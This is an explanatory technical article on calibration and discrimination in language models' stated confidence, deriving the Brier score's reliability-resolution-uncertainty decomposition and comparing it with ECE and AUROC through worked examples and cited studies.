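# Calibration versus discrimination in language models' stated confidence

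## What stated confidence is and two ways to judge it

A language model can give, along with its answer, a number for how likely that answer is to be right. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might reply "Canberra, 97%". This number is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. People and programs use it to decide which answers to accept and which to check. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a wrong answer with high stated confidence gets past the filters meant to catch it.

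Researchers judge a model's stated confidence by two properties. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it marks as 70% confident are right. Discrimination is how much higher stated confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other.

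### Asking for the number and marking the answer

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for it. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked the model to reply with only its best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". A short program then extracted both from the reply. They also tried asking for the probability in a second turn, asking for several guesses with a probability for each, and offering a list of phrases such as "Almost certain", which they converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people.

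Models that reason at length before answering need a more structured output. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had their model write, in order, its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of where the answer might be wrong, and its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. If a model had never learned to give such a number, they added an unfinished sentence about its confidence to the end of its output and let the model complete it.

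The next step is to mark the answer right or wrong. Exact match compares the answer with a reference character by character. This takes little computation, but it marks "Washington" wrong when the reference is "George Washington". For mathematics, a program called a verifier checks whether two expressions are equivalent. For trivia, Damani and colleagues gave a second language model the question, the reference and the answer, and had it reply yes or no. Tian and colleagues also used a model as judge, because exact match marked too many correct answers wrong.

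The rule for marking answers correct affects how calibrated a model looks. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers and stated confidences of five open models fixed and switched from a lenient string comparison to exact match. Measured accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on average. Stated confidence was above accuracy in all 15 pairings of model and dataset, so the stricter rule made the models look more overconfident.

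A stated confidence of 70% describes a group of answers, since any single answer is either right or wrong. Of all the answers to which a model attaches 70%, 70% should be right. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) in effect defines perfect calibration as Pr(right | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. Calibration depends on the set of questions, so a model could be perfectly calibrated on trivia and badly calibrated on law.

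### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right, and states 60% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not discriminate between right and wrong answers, so someone looking for the 400 wrong ones would have to check all 1,000. *CALIBER* (2026) makes this point about any model that always states its average accuracy, and Tian and colleagues note that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and states 50% confidence each time has no calibration error.

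The second model states 99% confidence in 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 80% in the other 500, of which 150 are right. These numbers are badly off, since the true rates are 90% and 30%. But a user who accepts only the 99% answers gets one error in ten and avoids 350 of the 400 mistakes. With a record of past results, the user can also easily calibrate the model by reading "99%" as 90% and "80%" as 30%. Relabelling can't separate the first model's right answers from its wrong ones, because all its answers carry the same label.

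A real model has behaved much like the first one. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) told OpenAI's GPT-4 to reason step by step through grade-school maths problems. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. The 6.4-point gap between its confidence and accuracy is near-optimal by the usual measure of calibration, but its confidence couldn't be used to tell which answers were wrong.

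### Token probability and agreement among samples

Stated confidence is text that the model generates like any other text. Researchers also use "confidence" for two other quantities, and comparisons between studies go wrong when readers confuse the three.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. An answer's token probability is the average probability of its tokens, which measures how likely the wording was. Lin and colleagues observe that a claim with many paraphrases has its probability spread over all of them, so each may have a low probability even when the claim is certain. A false claim can also have a high token probability. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally.

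Reasoning also distorts token probability. By the time a model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually settled on that answer, so the probability of repeating it is close to 1. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, Damani and colleagues found that token probability was poorly calibrated, differing from accuracy by 36 percentage points on average. Yet it discriminated between right and wrong answers better than any other method they compared there, with an AUROC of 0.72. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means no discrimination.

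Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang measured it after the question alone, it averaged 0.149, with an AUROC of 0.568. When they measured it for the same answers after the prompt that had produced them, it averaged 0.732, with an AUROC of 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it ranked answers better than token probability in the first case and worse in the second.

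Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from agreement among repeated samples, without asking it for a number. They ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and count how often the same answer comes back. With five samples from GPT-3.5 on grade-school maths, Xiong and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.548 for stated confidence to 0.927. Over five datasets, the average rose from 0.564 to 0.730. This takes five runs per question, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time is scored as fully confident. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, Tian and colleagues found that agreement among ten GPT-3.5 samples differed from accuracy by 45 points on average.

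### The studies of 2022 and 2023

Early studies used models that are now several generations old. In 2022 Lin and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with GPT-3's own accuracy on that type of problem. They believed they were the first to show that a model can express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words, and that the skill carries over to new kinds of arithmetic. It carried over unevenly. On questions with several correct answers, the mean squared error of the stated confidence was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for giving the same confidence for every question. On multiplication and division the figures were 0.155 and 0.153, so the fixed confidence did as well. In the same year *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), studied models of up to 52 billion parameters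 at the AI company Anthropic. It used token probabilities and a trained predictor rather than stated numbers, and concluded that large models can judge their own answers fairly well. Calibration and discrimination did not always change together in its results. Adding examples to the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC, and a predictor of whether the model knew the answer lost its calibration on new tasks but kept much of its discrimination.

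In 2023 Tian and colleagues reported that in chat models tuned on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than the frequencies found by sampling, often with half the error. Their tables show little improvement in discrimination. For GPT-3.5 on science exam questions, asking for four guesses with probabilities cut calibration error from 0.256 to 0.065, while their measure of how well confidence selects the accurate answers rose only from 0.752 to 0.763. A month later, Xiong and colleagues reported less encouraging results. Across five models and eight datasets, stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and GPT-4, the best of the five, had an average AUROC of only 0.627. Better prompts reduced calibration error but left discrimination close to chance.

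The more pessimistic reading has held up better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still finds that stated confidence clusters at a few high values, even after training meant to calibrate it. Whether stated confidence is better calibrated than other signals seems less settled than either 2023 study suggested. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset that Kim and Kang tested, changing only the text before the answer changed which signal was better calibrated. The 2023 studies also used different kinds of questions (mostly factual recall in one, much more reasoning in the other), which may explain part of their disagreement. Developers have since changed how they train models, and that change affects stated confidence more than any choice of prompt.

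### Why a reward for right answers gives no reason to state doubt

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own output instead of from examples to copy. The model makes multiple attempts at a question (Damani and colleagues used 32), and a reward function scores each one. The training algorithm then makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Over many thousands of questions, approaches that earn reward replace those that don't.

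Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* describes it as the standard way to train reasoning models. RLVR works well for improving accuracy.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model writes confidence q beside it. The expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, which does not depend on q, so it is the same whether the model writes 10% or 99%. Admitting ignorance earns a reward of 0, so even a guess with a one in twenty chance of being right has a higher expected reward. In Damani and colleagues' RLVR run, the model did not write a confidence during training, and they extracted one afterwards.

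This argument shows only that nothing in the reward holds confidence down, but there is some evidence that confidence does drift upward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, through RLVR on mathematics and tested it on a 2024 competition exam. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy also improved, but the model was highly confident even in answers it got wrong. These results come from one small model on one exam. Still, the narrowing is worrying in itself because it leaves less room to mark a wrong answer as doubtful.

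The obvious remedy is a reward that depends on both the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. Damani and colleagues take the RLVR reward and subtract the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The mean of that squared difference is the Brier score, and lower is better. *RL-ARC* (2026) also builds on the Brier score, arguing that it combines accuracy and calibration in one quantity.

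The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so the score alone doesn't show how well a model does on each. Of the two invented models above, the one that always writes 60% scores 0.24 and the one that writes 99% or 80% scores about 0.28. Lower is better, so the first model has the better score even though it states the same confidence for right and wrong answers. Training can lower the score by bringing stated confidence closer to accuracy, by widening the difference in accuracy between answers given high and low confidence, or by making more of the answers right. The score can be decomposed exactly into parts that measure these separately, so we can ask which part changes when the training methods of 2024 and 2025 improve the score.

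## How the Brier score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to score forecasts such as "70% chance of rain" without tempting forecasters to report something other than what they believed. Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) how to split the score into terms for calibration (reliability), how well the forecasts separate different outcomes (resolution), and how uncertain the outcomes were to begin with (uncertainty). The same algebra works for a language model if the event is "this answer is right" instead of "it rains".

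### The score

Suppose a model gives N answers. Let cᵢ be the confidence it states in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 when stated confidence is 100% on every right answer and 0% on every wrong one, and 1 when the reverse is true. A right answer at 70% confidence contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the average, and a wrong one contributes 0.7² = 0.49.

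Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome (both "rain" and "no rain"), so with two outcomes it gives twice this value and runs from 0 to 2. His ten example forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Some papers still use the doubled scale, and their scores must be halved to be comparable with the ones below.

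The score gives a forecaster no reason to shade the number. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The choice of q affects only (q − p)², which is zero when q = p. The expected score is therefore best when the stated probability is the true one, and statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The remaining part, p(1 − p), is the error that even an honest and well-informed forecaster can't avoid. Murphy's identity splits the average Brier score for a whole set of answers in a similar way.

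### Deriving Murphy's identity

Murphy's original derivation was long. According to Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, it involved repeatedly solving quadratic equations and relied on geometrical arguments. A shorter derivation uses variances, and Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe take essentially this approach in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*.

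To split the Brier score, we first group the answers by stated confidence. Group k contains nₖ answers, all with confidence pₖ, and a fraction aₖ of them are right. The group's share of all N answers is wₖ = nₖ/N, and the overall accuracy is a.

Now take one answer in group k and split its error in two by adding and subtracting aₖ:

pₖ − yᵢ = (pₖ − aₖ) + (aₖ − yᵢ)

Squaring gives

(pₖ − yᵢ)² = (pₖ − aₖ)² + 2(pₖ − aₖ)(aₖ − yᵢ) + (aₖ − yᵢ)²

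Average this over the group. The middle term vanishes, because aₖ is the average of the yᵢ in the group and so the differences aₖ − yᵢ average to zero. The last term becomes the variance of the outcomes in the group. For outcomes that are all 0 or 1, that variance is aₖ(1 − aₖ). The average squared error in group k is therefore (pₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ), and over all groups

Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² + Σₖ wₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ)

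The first sum is the reliability term, REL. The second is the average variance left inside the groups, and the law of total variance splits it further. That law states that the variance of all the outcomes equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between the group averages:

a(1 − a) = Σₖ wₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ) + Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − a)²

The left side is the uncertainty term, UNC, and the last sum is the resolution term, RES. So the average variance inside the groups is UNC − RES, and substituting it gives Murphy's identity:

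Brier = REL − RES + UNC

| Term | Formula | Range | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| REL | Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² | 0 to 1 | lower |
| RES | Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − a)² | 0 to UNC | higher |
| UNC | a(1 − a) | 0 to 0.25 | depends only on accuracy |

The name "reliability" is misleading, because a higher reliability term (REL) means worse calibration, and a perfectly calibrated model has a REL of zero. REL averages the squared gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, whereas the more common expected calibration error (ECE) averages their absolute size.

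### Models A, B and C

The two invented models in the previous section each answered 1,000 questions and got 600 right. Model A always states 60% confidence, while Model C states 99% on half its answers and 80% on the other half. A third model, Model B, divides its answers into the same halves as Model C but states the actual accuracy of each half, 90% and 30%.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | REL | RES | UNC | Brier |
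|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% on 500, 30% on 500 | 450 and 150 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 99% on 500, 80% on 500 | 450 and 150 | 0.129 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.279 |

All three models have the same accuracy, so UNC is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for each. Model A has a single group whose accuracy equals the overall accuracy, so its RES is zero. Models B and C each have two groups, with accuracies 0.3 above and 0.3 below the average, which gives both a RES of 0.3² = 0.09. Model C's confidence is 0.09 too high in one group and 0.50 too high in the other, so its REL is (0.09² + 0.50²) / 2, or about 0.129.

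C scores worse than A because its miscalibrated confidence adds 0.129 to its Brier score, while its resolution, which equals B's, subtracts only 0.09. Almost all of the 0.129 comes from stating 80% confidence on answers that are right 30% of the time.

Siegert shows a simpler way to compute the terms, using the Brier scores of three sets of confidence values: the stated values, the same values after each is replaced with its group's accuracy, and a constant equal to the overall accuracy. If Model C supplies the stated values, Model B is the corrected version and Model A is the constant. REL is C's score minus B's (0.279 − 0.150), which is how much the wrong numbers raise the Brier score. RES is A's score minus B's (0.240 − 0.150), which is how much the grouping would lower the constant's score if each group had the right number. UNC is A's score.

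Poor reliability (REL) is much easier to repair than poor resolution (RES). Zhu and Ebert, writing for weather forecasters, state that a statistical correction can in principle always restore reliability but cannot improve resolution.

GPT-4 fits the pattern of Model A. It got 93.6% of the grade-school maths problems right and always stated 100% confidence. Its Brier score of 0.064 looks excellent almost entirely because the model was right so often. UNC accounts for 0.060 of the score and REL for 0.004, while RES is exactly zero.

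### Why zero REL puts no floor under RES

REL compares each group's label with its accuracy. RES compares the groups' accuracies with one another, and the labels do not appear in its formula. Setting each label equal to its group's accuracy makes REL zero whatever the accuracies are, so a perfectly calibrated model can have any RES from zero to the maximum. At 60% accuracy, its Brier score can be anywhere from 0.24 down to 0.

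DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe the two ends of this range. One is a forecaster like Model A, who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day. They call this forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that frequency. The other is a forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100% and is always correct. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, go further and argue that nobody should use calibration to identify expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small. Brier had already warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies isn't enough to show how useful forecasts are. He said one must also know how often the forecaster uses each value, and he thought the most useful forecasts were generally those near 0 or 1.

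RES has an upper limit because the average variance inside the groups can't be negative. It reaches that limit, UNC, when every group is all right or all wrong. For the three models the limit is 0.24, so B and C achieve 0.09/0.24, or 37.5%, of what is possible. To reach the limit, a model's stated confidence would have to separate all its wrong answers from its right ones. The psychologist J. Frank Yates doubted that people could come close to this on factual questions. In *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), he used the example of whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer, and found it hard to imagine someone reliably recognising their wrong answers without knowing the right ones. His argument is strongest for questions with two options, because on an open question a person can know that they are guessing without knowing the answer.

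The limit also changes with accuracy. A model that gets 95% right has a UNC of only 0.0475, so its RES can't exceed that, however well it spots its errors. For the same reason, raw Brier scores are misleading when compared across different accuracies. Yates gives a hypothetical example of two diagnosticians who judge whether patients have a disease. The first has the better Brier score, 0.13 against 0.23. But 10% of the first one's patients had the disease and 45% of the second one's did, so UNC is 0.09 for the first and 0.2475 for the second. Subtracting UNC leaves REL − RES, which is +0.04 for the first and −0.0175 for the second. The first did worse than a constant forecast of 10% would have done, and the second did slightly better than a constant 45%.

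Yates treats UNC as outside the forecaster's control, as it is when the event is rain. For a language model, the event is whether its own answer is correct, and training can change how often it is. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, UNC falls from 0.24 to 0.09, and the Brier score can fall by 0.15 with no improvement in calibration or discrimination. If accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, UNC rises from 0.21 to 0.25, so a model can get better at the task while its Brier score gets worse.

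The formula for RES leaves out the labels, so RES doesn't depend on whether higher labels go with higher frequencies. Yates compares two market analysts. Prices rise 20% of the time when Analyst A says 20%, and 70% of the time when he says 70%. For Analyst B, prices always rise when he says 20% and never when he says 70%. B's labels are absurd, but an investor who noticed the pattern could profit by betting against his forecasts. If each analyst uses his two values equally often, A's Brier score is 0.185 and B's is 0.565, even though B has the highest possible RES. A model like Analyst B would have high RES but fail to discriminate in the sense used for stated confidence, which requires higher numbers on right answers. AUROC, which compares rankings, would fall below 0.5 for such a model, which is one reason to report it alongside RES.

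Some evidence from people suggests that REL and RES change separately. Yates describes a 1980 experiment in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff trained people to state probabilities on mostly factual questions and gave them feedback on each of Murphy's terms. Their REL generally improved, while their RES stayed about the same. Yates suspects that the experimenters explained REL in detail and RES hardly at all, so the difference may be due as much to the teaching as to the skill. He also cites the meteorologist Frederick Sanders, who found that weather forecasts were worse four days ahead than one day ahead largely because resolution declined.

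### The two-part version: calibration plus refinement

Before the law of total variance is applied, the derivation gives the Brier score as the sum of REL and the average variance within the groups, Σₖ wₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ), often called refinement. Refinement equals UNC − RES, so lower is better. It is 0.24 for model A and 0.15 for both B and C.

Terminology and sign conventions vary between papers. Sanders, who published the two-part split in 1963, called the second term "resolution", so in papers that follow him a low resolution is good, the opposite of Murphy's usage. DeGroot and Fienberg write scores as rewards, which reverses every sign. It is safest to check a paper's formula before interpreting the term.

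DeGroot and Fienberg also define refinement without using a score. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could imitate the second by randomly altering the first one's forecasts according to a fixed rule. Model B is more refined than Model A because anyone who has B's numbers can ignore them and state 60% each time, as Model A does, but no such rule can reproduce B's numbers from A's.

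Some pairs of models can't be ranked this way, because neither is more refined than the other. For example, a calibrated model might state 100% confidence on 200 answers, all of them right, and 50% on the other 800, of which 400 are right. Its RES is 0.04, less than half of Model B's. But it identifies a group of 200 answers with no errors, and changing B's stated confidence can't produce such a group, because B's best group is only 90% right. The Brier score ranks B higher, but a user who can't tolerate any errors would prefer the other model.

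The three-part version is more informative than the two-part one for stated confidence. The two-part version's refinement term combines a model's accuracy with how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it improves when either does. If a model always states the same confidence and training raises its accuracy from 60% to 90%, refinement improves from 0.24 to 0.09, even though the confidence still doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

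### Yates's covariance version

Yates proposed another split that needs no groups at all:

Brier = UNC + Var(c) + (mean c − a)² − 2 Cov(c, y)

Here Var(c) is the variance of the stated confidence, and (mean c − a)² is the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy, which measures overall overconfidence or underconfidence. The covariance equals the average confidence on right answers minus the average confidence on wrong ones, all multiplied by UNC. That difference is very close to the plain meaning of discrimination, and it is negative when a model is more confident on average in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

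Model B's average confidence is 75.0% on right answers and 37.5% on wrong ones. Multiplying the difference, 0.375, by 0.24 gives a covariance of 0.09, and the Brier score is 0.24 + 0.09 + 0 − 0.18 = 0.15. For Model C the averages are about 94.3% and 82.4%, which gives a covariance of only 0.0285. Its average confidence is also 29.5 percentage points above its accuracy, and its score is 0.24 + 0.009 + 0.087 − 0.057 = 0.279.

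The covariance depends on the labels, and C's are closer together, so it makes C look three times worse than B at telling right from wrong even though both models sort their answers identically. Yates's version may be better for showing what a user can see in the raw numbers, since a gap of 12 points is harder to notice than one of 37. RES measures how much information the numbers carry, however awkwardly the model expresses it. Yates considered his components more basic than Murphy's, and he showed that REL and RES are algebraically linked: REL = Var(c) + (mean c − a)² − 2 Cov(c, y) + RES. If the labels stay fixed while the groups' accuracies change, both terms generally change.

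Yates applied the split to forecasts from 38 volunteers, each of whom forecast 20 college basketball games. Their average Brier score was 0.2527. A forecaster who always stated the home teams' overall win rate would have scored 0.2275, and only nine of the 38 did better. On average, the volunteers gave the home team a probability just 0.074 higher in games it won than in games it lost. The variance of their forecasts was more than ten times the minimum needed to produce that difference. Yates attributes the excess variance to forecasters responding to factors unrelated to the result.

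That explanation is plausible for the basketball forecasts, but the excess isn't always noise. The same calculation gives Model B a minimum variance of 0.034, and its actual variance is 0.09, even though its confidence contains nothing irrelevant. Any calibrated forecaster whose forecasts vary and whose knowledge is imperfect will show some excess.

### Other proper scoring rules

The split also applies to scores other than squared error. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event, such as whether an answer is right, divides into a calibration part and a refinement part. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the three-part version to events with any finite number of outcomes.

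Two functions replace the squares in Bröcker's version. The divergence d(p, q) is the extra penalty a forecaster expects from stating p when the true probability is q. The entropy e(q) is the penalty that remains when the forecaster states q itself. The general identity is then

expected score = e(a) − Σₖ wₖ d(a, aₖ) + Σₖ wₖ d(pₖ, aₖ)

with the terms in the order uncertainty, resolution, reliability. For the Brier score d(p, q) is (p − q)² and e(q) is q(1 − q), which gives back Murphy's formulas. For the logarithmic score, which charges minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and e is the Shannon entropy, both standard quantities in information theory.

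With natural logarithms, the logarithmic scores of Models A, B and C are 0.673, 0.468 and 0.832. Uncertainty is 0.673, resolution is 0.205 for B and C, and C's reliability term is 0.364. The models rank in the same order as under the Brier score. But one wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the average logarithmic score infinite, which is why Yates preferred the Brier score. This matters for language models because they often state 100% confidence.

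Bröcker also proves more generally that relabelling can't create resolution. If one forecast is a function of another, its resolution is at most that of the original, under any strictly proper score. This applies to any program that takes only the stated confidence as input and returns a new number. Such a program keeps RES the same if it gives each group its own new label, and can lower it if it merges groups. Merging Model B's two groups produces Model A and loses the full 0.09.

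No general theorem ranks miscalibrated forecasts. Bröcker notes that even when one forecast contains all the information in another, it may score worse, because poor reliability can outweigh better resolution. Models C and A are an example. When neither forecast contains the other's information, he thinks their order probably depends on the choice of scoring rule.

### Estimating the terms from a test set

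The identity is exact when every answer in a group has the same stated confidence. Many evaluators instead group answers into bins, such as 80% to 100%, and label each bin with its average confidence. Stephenson and colleagues show that the three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. Recovering the score requires adding the variance of confidence within the bins and subtracting twice the covariance between confidence and outcomes within them.

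With five equal-width bins, Model C's 80% and 99% confidences both fall into the top bin, which has an average confidence of 89.5% and an accuracy of 60%. REL therefore appears to be 0.087 and RES zero. The three terms combine to 0.327, while the actual Brier score is 0.279. The within-bin terms account for the difference, and they now contain all of C's discrimination.

Authors disagree about where to put the leftover of −0.048. Stephenson and colleagues prefer to combine it with RES, because a one-to-one recalibration can't easily remove it. For Model C, this makes RES 0.048 and leaves REL at 0.087. Siegert's method of score differences puts it into REL, making REL 0.039 and RES zero. Without binning, REL is 0.129 and RES is 0.09. All three pairs give the correct Brier score of 0.279, so a reader can't tell from the total which method was used.

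Stephenson and colleagues examined 4,928 real forecasts of whether sea surface temperatures in the equatorial Pacific would be above normal. The Brier score was 0.19. The sum of the three binned terms exceeded it by up to 25% when they used few bins, but the discrepancy shrank towards zero as they added more. In Siegert's example of 27 yearly forecasts of European summer temperatures, the discrepancy was less than 0.0001 with five bins. The recalibration method mattered much more there. Replacing each bin's accuracy with a smooth fitted curve reduced REL from 0.022 to 0.010 and RES from 0.125 to 0.113.

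Models mostly state their confidence in a few round values, so evaluators can often group answers by exact value instead of using bins. If they do use bins, these should be narrow near the top of the scale, where most of the values are, because ten equal-width bins would put 90%, 95% and 99% together.

Narrow groups cause a different problem. A group's observed accuracy differs by chance from its true accuracy, θₖ. If the group's nₖ answers are independent, the observed accuracy has a variance of θₖ(1 − θₖ)/nₖ. REL squares the gap between label and observed accuracy, so this chance variation increases REL on average, even for a perfectly calibrated model. The average increase is the sum of θₖ(1 − θₖ) over the groups, divided by N. RES increases by nearly the same amount, because chance differences between groups also count towards it.

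If a model's true accuracy is 60% at every confidence value, its true RES is zero. But if it spreads 100 answers evenly over 20 values, the expected RES in the sample is about 0.046, half of what Model B achieves by real discrimination. With 1,000 answers over the same 20 values, it is about 0.005. If every answer has a different confidence value, each group contains one answer, and RES equals UNC, as it would if the model's confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones.

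The Brier score is unaffected because the errors in the terms cancel in the sum, so checking that the terms add up does not reveal the errors. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* notes that the sample decomposition also overstates how well a recalibrated forecast would score on new cases. An evaluator can reduce the errors in the terms by subtracting aₖ(1 − aₖ)/(nₖ − 1) from each group's squared gap in REL before averaging, with a similar correction for RES. The correction fails for groups with a single answer, which have to be merged with their neighbours first. On a test of 30 or 100 questions, a small change in either term after training may be due to chance.

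## What calibration error and AUROC measure, and what they miss

Papers on language models rarely report REL and RES, and usually give accuracy, the Brier score, expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC instead. ECE measures calibration and AUROC measures discrimination, so they correspond roughly to Murphy's REL and RES, but they are not the same quantities. With all four figures for a single dataset, a reader can calculate UNC exactly and put limits on REL and RES.

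### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, an evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. As before, wₖ is group k's share of the answers, pₖ its confidence and aₖ its accuracy:

ECE = Σₖ wₖ |pₖ − aₖ|

Model A states 60% confidence in every answer, and 60% of its answers are correct. Model B states 90% on one half of its answers and 30% on the other, and its accuracy on those halves is 90% and 30%. Both models have an ECE of 0 because their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Model C has the same accuracy as Model B on each half but states 99% and 80%, so the gaps between its confidence and accuracy are 0.09 and 0.50, and its ECE is their average, 0.295.

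*Beyond Confidence* (2026) calls ECE the "mean absolute analog" of REL. REL gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. If confidence is 0.1 too high on every answer, ECE is 0.1 and REL is 0.01. If it is 0.5 too high on a fifth of the answers and exactly right on the rest, ECE is still 0.1 but REL is 0.05.

The formula never compares one group's accuracy with another's, so ECE doesn't depend on RES. For example, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with a signal from consensus in the model's behaviour and a signal from its internal state. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, and the difference between the best and worst could be due to chance. Yet the consensus signal had more than double the RES of stated confidence. The comparison is slightly imprecise because these pooled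 figures use different questions for different signals.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience*. Their estimator finds 50 similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and reports the model's success rate on them. When they removed stated confidence from the search, ECE on reasoning tasks barely changed, from 0.023 to 0.021, but AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.741. They explain the low ECE as an artefact of scores that "huddle near the base rate", which is also how Model A gets its ECE of 0.

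ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups answers into bins. Suppose a model states 85% confidence on half its answers and gets 95% of them right, and states 95% on the other half and gets 85% right. With ten equal-width bins, the two confidence values fall in separate bins and ECE is 0.10. With five, they share a bin whose average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, and ECE is 0. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a variant of ECE because the usual one depends on the number and placement of bin edges.

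### AUROC

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. With N₊ right answers and N₋ wrong ones, it is

AUROC = (1 / N₊N₋) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1(cᵢ > cⱼ) + ½ · 1(cᵢ = cⱼ)]

where i runs over the right answers, j runs over the wrong ones, and 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Model B has 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, which makes 240,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 450 × 350 = 157,500 of them, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one has 30%. Another 450 × 50 + 150 × 350 = 75,000 pairs are tied and count half. AUROC is (157,500 + 37,500) / 240,000 = 0.8125. For Model A, every pair is tied, so AUROC is 0.5.

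| Model | ECE | REL | AUROC | RES | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.8125 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.295 | 0.129 | 0.8125 | 0.09 | 0.279 |

Models B and C have the same AUROC because AUROC depends only on which answer in a pair has the higher confidence. Any strictly increasing rescaling, such as replacing 30% with 80% and 90% with 99%, preserves these comparisons. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) preferred AUROC to ECE and the Brier score for this reason. They wanted to compare stated confidence, which is often on the wrong scale, with agreement among samples, which can take only a few values when there are few samples. A rescaling that merges values can change AUROC, just as it can lower RES.

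Like AUROC, RES doesn't change under a strictly increasing rescaling. Unlike AUROC, it doesn't depend on direction, as Yates's market analysts showed. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always states the opposite of the truth, which has the highest possible RES but an AUROC of 0.

Accuracy also affects AUROC and RES differently. Model B gives its higher label to 75% of its right answers and 12.5% of its wrong ones. If a model with 95% accuracy did the same, its AUROC would still be 0.8125, but its RES would be about 0.004, compared with 0.09 for Model B. RES falls partly because its maximum is lower at high accuracy, but it also falls as a share of that maximum, from 37.5% to about 9%. Even the answers with the lower label would be right 84% of the time. A very accurate model can therefore have a high AUROC even if its stated confidence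 gives little information about most individual answers.

AUROC and RES can rank two models differently even when the models have the same accuracy. Suppose a calibrated model, like Model B, gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, but states 0% on 240 answers that are all wrong and 79% on the other 760. Its AUROC is 0.80, slightly below Model B's, but its RES is 0.114, well above Model B's 0.09. RES rises with the square of the difference between a group's accuracy and the average, so a group that contains only errors raises it a lot. AUROC compares pairs of right and wrong answers, and in many of those pairs this model states the same confidence for both.

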